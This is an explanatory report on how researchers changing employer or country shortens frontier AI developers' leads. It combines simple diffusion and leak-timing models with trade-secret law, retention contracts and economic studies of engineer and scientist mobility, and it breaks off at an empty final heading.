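# How researcher mobility affects how long a frontier AI lead lasts

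## What a lead in frontier AI is and how rivals close it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and other developers tend to produce models of similar ability some months later. This lead affects which companies earn the most from AI and which countries have the strongest systems, and it limits how long a careful leader can spend on testing before a rival catches up. How long the lead lasts depends partly on how quickly the leader's knowledge spreads. Researchers take some of that knowledge with them when they change employer or country, and rivals get the rest from papers, released models, copied outputs and their own experiments.

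### What goes into a frontier model

"Frontier" has no settled technical meaning. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies it to any foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. But training compute is only a rough guide to ability. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov wrote that the statement covers most of the company's 2026 models, so the largest may have used more. Ability is the better measure, and by that measure a developer is at the frontier if nobody else's model can do clearly more.

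Developers train frontier models in two stages, described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The loss measures its prediction errors, so a lower loss is better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The result is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

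The work needs computing power, data, methods and skilled people, and a rival can copy some of these far more easily than others. Computing power comes from specialised chips in data centres. A rival can't use chips that someone else is using, so it has to buy or rent its own. Data and model weights are files, which are easy to copy. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a technical report on six models from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which published nearly everything it used. The largest model's weights take up 758 gigabytes and the training data 21.6 terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard disks. Companies that want to keep such files to themselves have to rely on secrecy and security.

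Two companies can use the same method at once if both know it. A researcher, however, normally works for one employer at a time, so when a researcher leaves the leading company, their labour moves to the new employer. The new employer also gains the researcher's knowledge, but the leader does not lose it, because it still has its documents and the colleagues who shared that knowledge.

A company gains little from copying what it cannot apply. Economists call a follower's ability to use what it learns its absorptive capacity, which depends on its staff, experience and equipment. In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) tracked students of leading AI scientists who joined companies. They argue that hiring such people raises absorptive capacity, and that the value of an innovation also depends on supporting assets, which in AI include data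 and computing resources. Someone who knows how to run a training job on tens of thousands of chips is much less useful to a firm that has a few hundred.

### Lead, lag and capability gap

A frontier lead is how many months after the most capable developer a named rival reaches the same level of ability. This interval is also called the rival's lag. A capability gap is the difference between two developers' scores on the same date, measured in points.

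Suppose a test scores models on an open-ended scale. Developer A reaches 150 points on 1 March and improves by 1 point a month. Developer B reaches 150 on 1 September. B's lag at that level, and therefore A's lead, is six months. By then A has reached 156, so the capability gap is 6 points. If A had improved by 2 points a month, it would have reached 162, and the gap would have been 12 points with the same six-month lag. The gap in points can therefore widen without the rival falling further behind in time.

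The lead can also change from one level to the next. In the first case, A reached 156 on 1 September. If B improves by 1.5 points a month from then on, it reaches 156 on 1 January, four months after A. The lead has fallen from six months to four although A never slowed down. B may have bought more chips, read a useful paper or hired some of A's staff, but nobody can tell which from the scores alone.

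### How knowledge reaches rivals

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of agreements to restrain AI development, splits a follower's progress into its own research and what it picks up from the leader. If F is the leader's ability and F_B the follower's, then while the follower is behind:

monthly growth of F_B = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

Diffusion is the spread of the leader's knowledge, and δ is the fraction of the capability gap it closes each month. With a gap of 6 points and a δ of 0.1, diffusion adds 0.6 points a month to the follower's own progress. This gain shrinks as the gap narrows and stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

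The δ in this equation lumps together several channels. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) mentions deliberate releases, security breaches and the movement of people. A fuller list looks like this:

- People who move take what they know to a new employer or country. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the people at frontier organisations as a small, dense network and treats moves between those organisations as a mechanism of knowledge transfer.
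- Papers and technical reports let anyone read about a method, but the developer chooses what to include and when to publish.
- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can then copy, modify and host it beyond the developer's control, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. They get the capability at once, though not necessarily the recipe behind it.
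- Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, does this with its own models: in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) its researchers describe merging more than ten specialist "teachers" into a single "student". A rival can try something similar with answers that it collects from a leader's public service.
- Theft can come from outside intruders or from insiders who copy files. The California Legislature requires large frontier developers to publish how they approach securing unreleased weights against both.

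Rivals also shorten the lead by independently rediscovering what the leader found. This belongs to the "own research" part of the equation, since no information leaves the leader. It is probably common, because competing teams build on the same published research and work on the same problems.

Knowing that a result is possible also helps rivals catch up. Before anyone has shown the result, a team has to weigh the resources each experiment would take against the chance that no method works. Afterwards, the team can learn from an announcement without any technical detail that a solution exists, which gives it reason to persist through the first failures. Companies guard even indirect evidence about their methods. When the evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),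 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

### Tacit and codified knowledge

Codified knowledge is written down fully enough for a stranger to use. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and that documents do not convey. Baviskar and colleagues call frontier AI knowledge "highly tacit and fast-moving", since much of it consists of rules of thumb that are not yet in textbooks or courses.

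During pretraining the loss should fall smoothly, but sometimes it jumps. *K2-V2* (2025), an earlier report from the Abu Dhabi team, reports that these spikes often result from aggressive learning-rate schedules (the learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights). Many spikes pass on their own, but a bad one can ruin the run. Engineers then return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at an earlier step, and continue training from there.

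The *K2-Horizon* team automated part of this response. Every 30 minutes a program checks the recent losses and restarts training from a checkpoint if ten steps in a row exceed 0.97 and the largest exceeds 1.2. Anyone can copy that rule, although the thresholds suit only that run's loss range. The rule was not always enough. Near step 199,500 of the largest model's first training phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and restarts from the nearest checkpoint kept failing at almost the same step. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but the problem reappeared later. Around step 200,500 the run restarted more than forty times from one checkpoint before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. The team had deliberately left out a guard against such loops so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who would then decide how far to go back. The report shows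 which rollbacks worked in this run but gives no general rule for choosing the next one.

DeepSeek's engineers had the same kind of trouble and found that rollbacks did not stop the spikes from recurring. They linked the spikes to extreme values in the layers that send each piece of text to specialised subnetworks. Two remedies worked: choosing the subnetworks with a slightly older version of the weights, and limiting the size of certain internal values. They published both in *DeepSeek-V4* and acknowledged that they do not fully understand why the remedies work. A follower can now use them without repeating the search or understanding why they work.

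Other know-how concerns settings that fail. When the Abu Dhabi team applied its reinforcement-learning recipe for mathematics to its smallest model, the model's outputs lost their variety, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding instead. The team also tested data mixtures, and it projected that the mix that did best in models with 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three candidates at 32 billion. A newcomer who could run only small experiments would have chosen that mix, although the projected loss was only about two points on the benchmark average.

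Papers also often leave out the ideas that a team tried and dropped. The Abu Dhabi team decided against pipeline parallelism, a way of spreading a model's layers over different chips, because its work on *K2-V2* had shown that the chips would spend too much time idle. Remembering that result saved the team an experiment, and a researcher who changes jobs can do the same for a new employer.

But this sort of knowledge goes out of date. In the earlier project, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the later one, where the team held the learning rate constant for most of its models, spikes kept occurring late in the runs. The two reports appeared less than a year apart, and an engineer who left between them would have left with the wrong expectation.

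Tacit knowledge can also be written down. The Abu Dhabi team published its training logs, code and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can study its failures as well as its successes. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) used 682 public runs to test whether language models can judge a training run from its first 20%. The strongest models matched the best curve-fitting method on smooth losses, and showing them related runs cut their error on loss curves by 39%. No monitor reliably detected failures in advance. The paper concludes that the judgement a researcher applies before committing compute is "measurable, partly learnable, and bounded by the log". If the same is true at the frontier, a leader's private logs are valuable, and a follower without them has more reason to hire people who have seen them.

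### What a departing researcher may take

American law distinguishes a person's skill from an employer's trade secrets. According to LexisNexis's *Defending Trade Secrets Under the Economic Espionage Act*, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has economic value because others do not know it, and its owner has made reasonable efforts to protect it. Any type of information can qualify, including code or a list of failed experiments. Misappropriation covers acquiring a secret by improper means and wrongfully using it.

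A researcher who leaves is allowed to take general skills, judgement gained from rescuing failing training runs, and anything already public. Code, private datasets, weights and internal documents must stay behind, as must secrets the researcher has only memorized.

Employers have limited power to stop a researcher from joining a rival. Under the U.S. *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016*, owners of trade secrets can sue for damages and courts can forbid the use of a secret. But a court order under the Act cannot prevent anyone from taking a job. Any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also cannot conflict with state laws against restraints on practising a lawful profession. Where state law allows, some employers use non-compete agreements, which bar departing employees from joining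 a rival for a set period. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a legal argument that confidentiality agreements can have a similar effect if they cover more than real secrets and deter people from using their general skills.

The line between a researcher's skill and a former employer's secrets is hard to enforce. Copying files may leave traces on the company's systems, but steering a new team away from a dead end leaves none. The researcher may not even be sure whether that advice drew on skill or on a secret.

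### The question in months

The effect of researcher mobility on a lead is how many months longer or shorter the lead would be if more or fewer researchers moved while chips, publications, released models and everything else stayed the same. A count of departures does not measure this effect, because the follower might have learned the same things anyway.

Suppose the leader finds a method in January, and the follower would have had it working by October with the help of a published paper. Instead, a researcher leaves the leader, joins the follower in June and has the method working by August. The move saves the follower two months on that method, but it shortens the overall lead by less than that if the follower is also short of chips.

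The effect of mobility is the amount by which δ in the equation would fall if people stayed where they were. The channels affect one another, so simple subtraction will not give this amount. A researcher hired from the leader can help a team get more out of a paper or an open-weight model, and a sufficiently detailed paper can make the hire unnecessary. Departures also slow the leader, which has to replace the labour it loses, and leaders hire from followers too. An estimate in months has to count the effects on both the leader and its followers.

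## A simple model of how departures shorten a lead

In the simplest case, the leading company has one secret, a training method that no rival uses. We assume for now that rivals can get it only by hiring someone who knows it.

### How long one secret lasts

Let N be the number of people at the leader who know the method. Let m be the share of them who leave for rivals in a year, and p the share of those leavers who can re-create the method in their new job. If newcomers learn the method as others leave, N stays constant, and N × m × p capable people reach rivals each year. The average wait for the first of them is

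mean wait = 1 / (N × m × p) years

The table shows three cases with p = 0.3. The inputs are illustrative. The last column assumes that departures happen at random and at a steady rate.

| People who know (N) | Share leaving for rivals each year (m) | Mean wait | Chance that the secret lasts a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | about 5 months | 11% |
| 10 | 15% | about 27 months | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | about 80 months | 86% |

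A few long waits pull up these averages. In the first case, half of all such secrets would be out in under four months.

Because the three inputs multiply, halving any one of them doubles the wait. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, makes a similar argument about N, that a technique is more likely to leak when more employees and contractors work with it. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up secrets so that few people know any one of them. The twenty experts it consulted judged former employees a feasible source of leaks even for the least capable attackers. They were judging what could happen, and the study did not count actual leaks.

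The value of p depends on how complex the secret is. Someone can explain a tuning trick in a few sentences, while a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. If every leaver could re-create the method, the wait in the first case would drop to 1.6 months.

These waits end when any rival gets the method. If leavers spread evenly over four rivals, a particular rival waits four times as long, or about 21 months in the first case. It then needs more time to get the method working.

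### The gap a follower settles into

The leader keeps making discoveries, so a rival can learn every old secret and still be behind. Nelson and Phelps (1966) described this kind of catching up for technology in general in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They noted that better-educated farmers tended to adopt new methods earlier, and argued that education helped them recognize promising ideas. In the more realistic of their two models, the technology in use improves at a rate proportional to its distance from the best technology known, and education determines the proportion.

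Their follower does no research of its own. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, added the follower's own growth in order to compare the productivity of countries. A version for two AI developers needs three symbols:

- g is the leader's improvement in points per year.
- h is the improvement that the follower achieves by its own work, also in points per year.
- d is the diffusion rate, the yearly counterpart of the monthly δ in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

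The gap then changes as follows:

yearly change in gap = g − h − d × gap

A gap that starts small widens until the follower improves as fast as the leader, and from then on it stays constant. Setting the change to zero gives its size, and dividing by g turns points into time:

steady gap = (g − h) / d points

steady lag = (1 − h/g) / d years

Suppose the leader improves by 14 points a year, the follower gains 7 from its own research, and d is 1. The gap settles at 7 points and the lag at 6 months. At that gap, the follower gains 7 points a year from its own research and 7 from the leader, matching the leader's 14.

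If d doubles, the steady gap halves to 3.5 points and the lag halves to 3 months. The gap narrows gradually, from 7 points to 4.8 after six months and 4.0 after a year.

The lag depends on the ratio h/g, so a faster frontier does not lengthen the lead if the follower's own work speeds up in proportion. If the leader's pace doubles to 28 points a year and the follower's own work doubles to 14, the gap grows to 14 points but the lag is still 6 months. If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows to 21 points and the lag to 9 months.

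All this assumes that d is fixed, which may be wrong. In Nelson and Phelps's simpler model, technology in use trailed the frontier by a fixed time. They found this unsatisfactory partly because the lag didn't depend on how profitable the unused techniques were. Likewise, a follower 14 points behind may have more to gain from catching up than one 7 points behind, and may spend more on learning from the leader.

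The waiting-time formula helps explain what makes up d. If every secret the follower lacks has the same chance of reaching it each year, the number it gains is proportional to the number it lacks. With 50 people per secret, 15% leaving and four equally attractive rivals, departures contribute 2.25 / 4, or about 0.56, to one rival's d. Suppose papers, released models and copied outputs contribute another 0.44, so that d is 1. If all moves stopped and nothing else changed, d would fall to 0.44 and the lag would rise from 6 months to about 14.

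With only 10 people per secret, departures contribute about 0.11. The lag is then about 11 months, and stopping all moves adds only about 3 more months. A ban on moves and strict compartments therefore partly duplicate each other.

### What a follower needs in order to learn

The diffusion rate also depends on the follower's absorptive capacity, its ability to use what it learns. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that this ability comes largely from what a firm already knows, and that firms build it by doing their own research. A follower that cuts its research budget therefore loses both research output and some of its ability to learn from others. In the example, halving h from 7 to 3.5 lengthens the lag from 6 to 9 months if d stays at 1. If d also falls to 0.75 because the follower learns less well, the lag is 12 months.

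Hiring is an imperfect substitute. Cohen and Levinthal point out that newcomers lack knowledge specific to their new firm, such as its routines and who can help with what. They cite earlier research that found considerable delays before new technical staff fitted in. One well-informed hire also can't make up for colleagues who know too little to follow what the hire explains. In the waiting-time formula, p therefore depends on the match between the person and the employer. The same engineer might re-create a method in weeks at one company and never manage it at another.

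Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, using research spending in the mid-1970s. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Spending did rise with the relevance of basic science, which is harder to absorb because it is seldom tailored to a firm's needs. It did not rise with the relevance of applied science overall. The result for computer science, which they classed as applied, was closer to that for basic science, and they suggested that this was because the field's rapid pace made it harder to keep up with. The test is indirect, since it measures what firms spent and not how quickly they learned.

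They also warn of "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fail to see which developments matter, and the cost of returning rises as the field moves on. The steady-gap formula cannot produce lockout, because under that formula a follower learns more the further it falls behind.

Benhabib and Spiegel tried a variant in which learning slows when the leader's technology is too far ahead for the follower to use. The follower then keeps up only if its unaided growth plus the most it can gain from learning exceeds the leader's growth. If the leader grows by 10% a year and the follower manages 4% alone, learning must be able to add more than 6%. They fitted both versions to data on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the variant, in which countries can keep falling further behind, fitted better. By its estimates, 27 countries had too little schooling to keep pace with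 the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. National schooling is a poor stand-in for an AI company's staff and equipment, so this evidence makes it plausible that a follower in AI could be locked out, but it can't be used to locate the threshold.

A shortage of chips could create such a threshold. Below it, hiring the leader's researchers would do little to shorten the lag.

### Paying researchers to stay

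An employer can also try to lower m. *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel* (Pakes and Nitzan, 1982) analysed a firm whose scientist learns something valuable during a project and can take it to a rival. The firm offers a starting wage plus a bonus that it pays only if the scientist stays.

Suppose the project earns 100 if no rival has its results. A scientist who left would take 40 of that and spend 10 on setting up, for a net gain of 30. The employer can avoid a loss of 40 by paying a bonus of 30, so it pays and the scientist stays. In the model, the bonus doesn't raise the expected wage bill, because scientists who expect it will accept a lower starting wage. Pakes and Nitzan suggest stock options as a practical form of the bonus, because both their value and the temptation to leave rise with the project's success.

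Pakes and Nitzan conclude that an employer free to set any contract need not fear mobility. If wages cannot go low enough to offset the bonus, mobility may reduce profits, but the firm still keeps the scientist. The scientist leaves only if the move makes the employer and scientist better off in total. This can happen if the project also produced a discovery that another firm could exploit better, or if the scientist would win business from third parties. If the scientist in the example would also take 25 from other firms, the scientist gains 55 by leaving and the employer loses 40, so the employer does better to let the scientist go. They thought such conditions could explain why semiconductor researchers so often left to found rivals.

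Frontier AI probably meets the third-party condition. A follower that catches up can win customers from other followers as well as from the leader, so it may be willing to pay more for a researcher than the leader would lose if that researcher left.

The contract is also harder to use with large teams. Pakes and Nitzan argue that their result still holds when several scientists know the secret, provided that the employer pays each one enough to stay and cuts starting wages to match. But if 50 people could each gain 30 by being the first to leave, the bonuses would total 1,500 on a project that earns 100. To offset that, the scientists would have to pay for their jobs in advance. The contract therefore works best for secrets that few people know, which are also the ones that last longest without it.

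Recent reporting suggests that pay has a limited effect on whether researchers stay. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies struggling to keep elite researchers despite enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources. These researchers can choose among employers with different cultures and missions, whereas the scientists in the model care only about money. But according to Fortune (2026), a former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at the start-up Thinking Machines said that departures there had more to do with money than anything else. Fortune also reported that Google and Meta had offered researchers stock that they could sometimes turn into cash within months, while options in younger companies may look riskier. Stock that pays out this quickly helps attract researchers but soon stops giving them a reason to stay.

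### Relaxing the assumptions

The waiting-time formula treats each secret separately, but a large advance may depend on several. Suppose the advance has three parts, each known to a different group of 50 people. With the inputs from the first case, a rival waits about 10 months on average to get all three parts, compared with 5 months for one. With groups of 10, the wait for all three is about four years. But if the same people know all three parts, one departure can give the rival everything and close the gap all at once.

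Compartments thus protect a bundle of secrets better than a single secret, but they also slow the leader's own research. In the steady-gap example, the leader improves by 14 points a year without compartments. If compartments reduce d from 1 to 0.8, they lengthen the lead only if the leader still improves by more than about 11.7 points a year. If they slow research by more than about a sixth, they shorten the lead.

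Departing researchers' knowledge also goes out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some techniques to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. If a secret stays useful for a year on average, the chance that it leaks while still useful is 69% in the first case of the table, 31% in the second and 13% in the third. So with the 80-month wait, most such secrets would never reach a rival in time to be useful.

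*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, a 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a rough idea of how quickly inside knowledge ages. In it, Buck guessed that having an AI company's private information would be about as helpful as seeing semi-public information 2.5 months early, and reported that company staff gave similar answers. But the guess concerns a well-connected safety researcher, who has little use for many of the details that a rival's engineers would want. Some secrets also last longer than 2.5 months. By Buck's account, OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for 10 months.

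A single hire has only a temporary effect because knowledge ages. Suppose a new recruit brings methods worth 3 points and cuts the gap from 7 points to 4. The follower now has less left to learn from the leader, so the gap widens again, reaching 5.5 points after about eight months if d is 1. The follower needs a continuing flow of recruits to keep the lag shorter.

If moves stopped, the other channels might grow, but the calculation in which the lag rose from 6 months to 14 held them constant. A rival that can't hire the leader's staff could spend more on studying the leader's papers and outputs, and people talk without changing jobs. Buck reports learning about one company from friends at another, and occasionally hearing what seemed to be important proprietary secrets. If the other channels grew from 0.44 to 0.7, the lag would rise to only about 9 months.

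The reverse could also happen. Buck expects that a leader whose AI systems were speeding up its research might release models later, and that gossip might stop. With g at 28, h at 7 and d at 0.5, the lag would be 18 months. Departures would then account for a larger share of the remaining diffusion.

Finally, researchers move in both directions. Axios describes frontier AI as a tightly connected ecosystem whose companies hire from the same small pool. A leader that hires researchers from followers gains their labour and knowledge it may lack, since a company can be ahead overall without knowing everything its rivals know. If researchers whose work adds half a point a year move from the follower to the leader, their labour alone raises g to 14.5, lowers h to 6.5 and lengthens the lag from 6 months to 6.6. If they move from the leader to the follower instead, the lag shrinks to 5.3 months,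 even if they carry no secrets.

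## Statistical studies of scientists and engineers who change employer or country

The formulas in the previous section need numbers for how quickly secrets leak and how much a follower learns from the people it hires. Economists have estimated similar quantities for decades, mostly for manufacturers and universities. Their studies give some idea of when hiring transfers knowledge and how easily a simple comparison exaggerates the effect, but none measures a frontier AI lead in months.

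### How soon rivals find out

Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American manufacturers for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Once the product or process existed, they generally learned in detail how it worked within about a year.

These averages combine every channel, so leaks through departing staff alone would have taken at least as long. Rivals who know how a product works may also still be unable to make it. In an earlier study of 48 product innovations, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) found that rivals had imitated about 60% of the patented ones within four years.

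A firm can only estimate when its rivals learned something, and these answers are over forty years old. Buck's guess that an AI company's private information is worth about 2.5 months suggests knowledge spreads much faster in AI. But Buck compared insiders with well-connected outsiders, while Mansfield asked about rival firms in general.

### Following people and ideas through patents

To separate the effect of people moving from other ways knowledge spreads, researchers have to track both individuals and ideas, and patents let them do both. A patent names its inventors and usually the company that owns it, so an engineer who appears on one company's patents and later on another's has probably changed jobs. Patents also cite earlier patents, so if the new employer starts citing the engineer's old work, some knowledge has probably moved too.

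Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, applied this method to important semiconductor inventions. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and that this was more common where engineers often moved between local firms. In a history of Silicon Valley quoted by Singh and Agrawal (2010) in *Recruiting for Ideas*, AnnaLee Saxenian puts average yearly staff turnover at the region's electronics firms above 35% in the 1970s. However, Silicon Valley differed from other regions in many ways, so we can't tell from a comparison of regions how much of the pattern came from job changes.

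Following individual engineers gives more direct evidence. *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) looked at engineers who had patented first for American chip companies and later for Korean or Taiwanese ones. The researchers found 78 probable matches by name and kept 28 after removing doubtful cases. The 82 patents these engineers filed after moving cited earlier patents 572 times. The researchers matched each cited patent with a control, an uncited patent from the same technology class with the closest possible application date. The engineers' former employers owned significantly more of the cited patents than of the controls. The shares should have been equal if the engineers had brought nothing with them.

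The researchers ran the same test for the region where each engineer had worked. The difference was again positive but not statistically significant, although a sample of 28 people could easily miss a modest effect. The test also doesn't show that anyone else at the new company learned anything, because engineers who continued their earlier work would cite their old employer too.

### Why movers are a misleading sample

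Researchers who change jobs are not a random sample. Companies try to hire people whose work is good and relevant to their plans, and would probably have used some of that work without hiring them. Palomeras and Melero (2010) found in *Markets for Inventors* that the quality of IBM inventors' work was one predictor of who left. Singh and Agrawal found that even before companies hired inventors, they cited those inventors' patents more often than similar patents.

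Singh and Agrawal therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a company cites a future recruit's patents 4 times a year and a matched set of other patents twice a year. After the recruit arrives, the numbers are 9 and 3. Comparing only the later numbers would give an effect of 6 citations a year. But the company already cited the recruit's patents 2 more times a year than the matched set before the move, so the estimated effect is 4.

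By this method, hiring an inventor increased a company's use of that person's earlier patents by about 202%. The increase was small in absolute terms, from 0.014 to 0.040 citations a year for each earlier patent. For a recruit with ten patents, that is about one extra citation every four years.

Almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own earlier work. Inventors who had not collaborated with the recruit accounted for only about a third. The recruit's share remained high over time, although Singh and Agrawal had expected it to shrink as colleagues learned. A company that hires a rival's researcher may therefore lose much of the benefit if that person soon leaves.

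One remaining source of bias is that a company may hire someone because it is about to enter that person's field, in which case it would have started citing the field's patents even without the hire. Singh and Agrawal acknowledge that ruling this out would require something close to an experiment that moved people at random.

Selection could also cause studies of actual moves to underestimate the secrets a more typical researcher could take to a rival. In Pakes and Nitzan's model, employers pay people enough to stay if their departure would be costly. If AI companies manage to do this, the people who leave know fewer secrets than the people who stay.

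### What patents miss

Patent citations are an imperfect record of learning, even in industries that patent heavily. Singh and Agrawal note that applicants add some citations to avoid lawsuits and that patent examiners add many others. They defend the measure because, in large samples, citations correlate quite well with actual knowledge flows.

The bigger problem with using patents to study AI companies is that much of what keeps a frontier developer ahead is valuable only as a secret, and a patent would make it public. Nobody patents the knowledge that a certain data mixture works badly in large models, or a feel for how far to roll back a failing training run. American patent applications also normally stay unpublished for 18 months, so citations by others are a poor way to detect learning between companies that are only a few months apart.

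The patent studies provide good evidence that people carry useful technical knowledge to new employers, but they can't give a value for δ, the share of the capability gap that diffusion closes each month.

### When a hire brings new knowledge

Not all hires transfer knowledge equally well. In a companion paper about engineers who left American firms for foreign ones, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, found that transfer was more likely under three conditions:

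- The hiring firm depended less on its own past lines of research.
- The engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew.
- The engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies.

A move between two leading AI companies fits at least the last two conditions poorly, because the companies build similar models and a new arrival is likely to work on the main product. A company just entering the field should learn more from the same person, because a firm that already knows almost as much as the recruit has little left to learn. That company still needs enough related knowledge to understand the recruit's work, as Cohen and Levinthal argued.

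Citations may also understate the value of hires in core areas. When a company starts working on an unfamiliar topic, its patents will cite different sources, but its citations may not change if a recruit helps it waste fewer training runs on a familiar topic.

The companion paper also found that moves between countries transferred knowledge about as well as moves within one country. Distance and national borders therefore do not necessarily protect a lead if people are free to move and their new employers can use what they know.

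Samsung's entry into memory chips shows how hard it is to isolate people's contribution. Song and colleagues interviewed people in the Korean and Taiwanese industries and obtained a Samsung document listing the company's 36 development team leaders in 1989. Fourteen had worked abroad, mostly for American companies. Another fourteen had graduate degrees from major American research universities but had not worked for US companies. The other eight had neither studied nor worked abroad.

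Samsung entered the business in 1983 with a chip design licensed from the American company Micron. Competitors predicted that it would need more than three years to produce the chip. Its new laboratory in Silicon Valley, which hired experienced engineers from American firms, helped it master the design and production process in six months. Ten months later the laboratory had its own design for the next generation, which was rated better than Micron's.

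But Samsung used several channels at once. Besides licensing designs, it got help from equipment makers that wanted to show off their newest machines, and by 1987 it was spending 12.6% of sales on research. Micron had been reluctant to share important know-how, so the engineers probably made the licence more valuable. If Samsung had lacked just one of the two, either the licence or the engineers, it might still have lost most of those months, so adding the two losses would count some months twice.

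### What happens when moving gets harder

A change in the law can help with the selection problem because it affects how many people move for reasons unrelated to their individual talent. Michigan had long refused to enforce non-compete agreements, but in 1985 it passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to compare inventors in Michigan with inventors in states that still didn't enforce such agreements, before and after the change.

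Inventors in Michigan became less likely to change employers relative to inventors elsewhere. The effect was strongest for people whose skills were specific to their firm and for specialists in narrow technical fields, who are also the most likely to know secrets that few others know. Nobody seems to have planned the change, so Michigan's companies probably did not lobby for it in response to a wave of departures. The study's main limit for the present question is that it measured moves and not what the movers brought with them.

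In the waiting-time formula, non-competes reduce m, the share of people who leave for rivals. The threat of a lawsuit can also reduce p, the share of leavers who re-create a secret at their new job. Agarwal and colleagues studied job changes in the semiconductor industry and found that a firm's reputation for suing could stop former employees from using its knowledge elsewhere. This was especially true if the new employer was small and could not afford a legal fight, according to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy. Large AI companies can afford one, so a reputation for suing would probably deter them less than it deters start-ups. Whether non-competes actually bind AI researchers depends heavily on where they work.

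### When politics moves scientists between countries

Political upheavals have moved many scientists at once, for reasons largely unrelated to the receiving country's research plans. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars from German universities, and some of the chemists among them went to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patenting in these chemists' fields with American patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose 31% more in the émigrés' fields.

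Émigrés could have chosen America because their fields were already growing there. To account for this, the researchers used the fields of all dismissed chemists, wherever they ended up, to predict where the gains should appear. They again found a substantial increase. Most of it came from new researchers entering the fields rather than established inventors becoming more productive. Such growth takes years because newcomers have to train or change direction first. It can change which country leads a field in the long run, but the finding is little help in judging how soon a rival six months behind would catch up.

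The emigration of scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed offers a test of whether published knowledge is used more when the people who produced it move. *Immigration and Ideas* (Ganguli, 2015) tracked American citations to papers that Russian scientists had written in the Soviet era. After a scientist moved to the United States, citations to their old papers rose relative to those of similar papers. The papers most likely to benefit included ones that Americans could already obtain. So access alone had not been enough, and the scientists' arrival led Americans to use their earlier papers more.

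Researchers who bring new knowledge to a country do not always raise its total output. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran found that Americans who worked on the same topics as the arriving Soviet mathematicians became less productive. Some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' own work made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much.

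The likely reason is that university posts and journal pages were limited, so newcomers partly displaced the people already there. AI companies have been expanding quickly, so newcomers are less likely to displace people from jobs there. But if a company has too few chips for its researchers' experiments, an additional researcher may mainly take computing time from colleagues.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines what happened to science when papers, rather than people, stopped crossing borders during the First World War and the boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies that followed. After 1914, scientists cited recent work from the other side less often. Compared with scientists who had relied on leading research from home, those who had relied on leading foreign research published fewer papers in top journals, produced less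 work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

War disrupts science in many ways, but comparing scientists within the same countries controls for much of that general disruption. Losing access to recent publications measurably harmed even established scientists, who had plenty of tacit knowledge. This suggests that people are not the only means by which knowledge spreads.

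### Hiring AI talent and company performance

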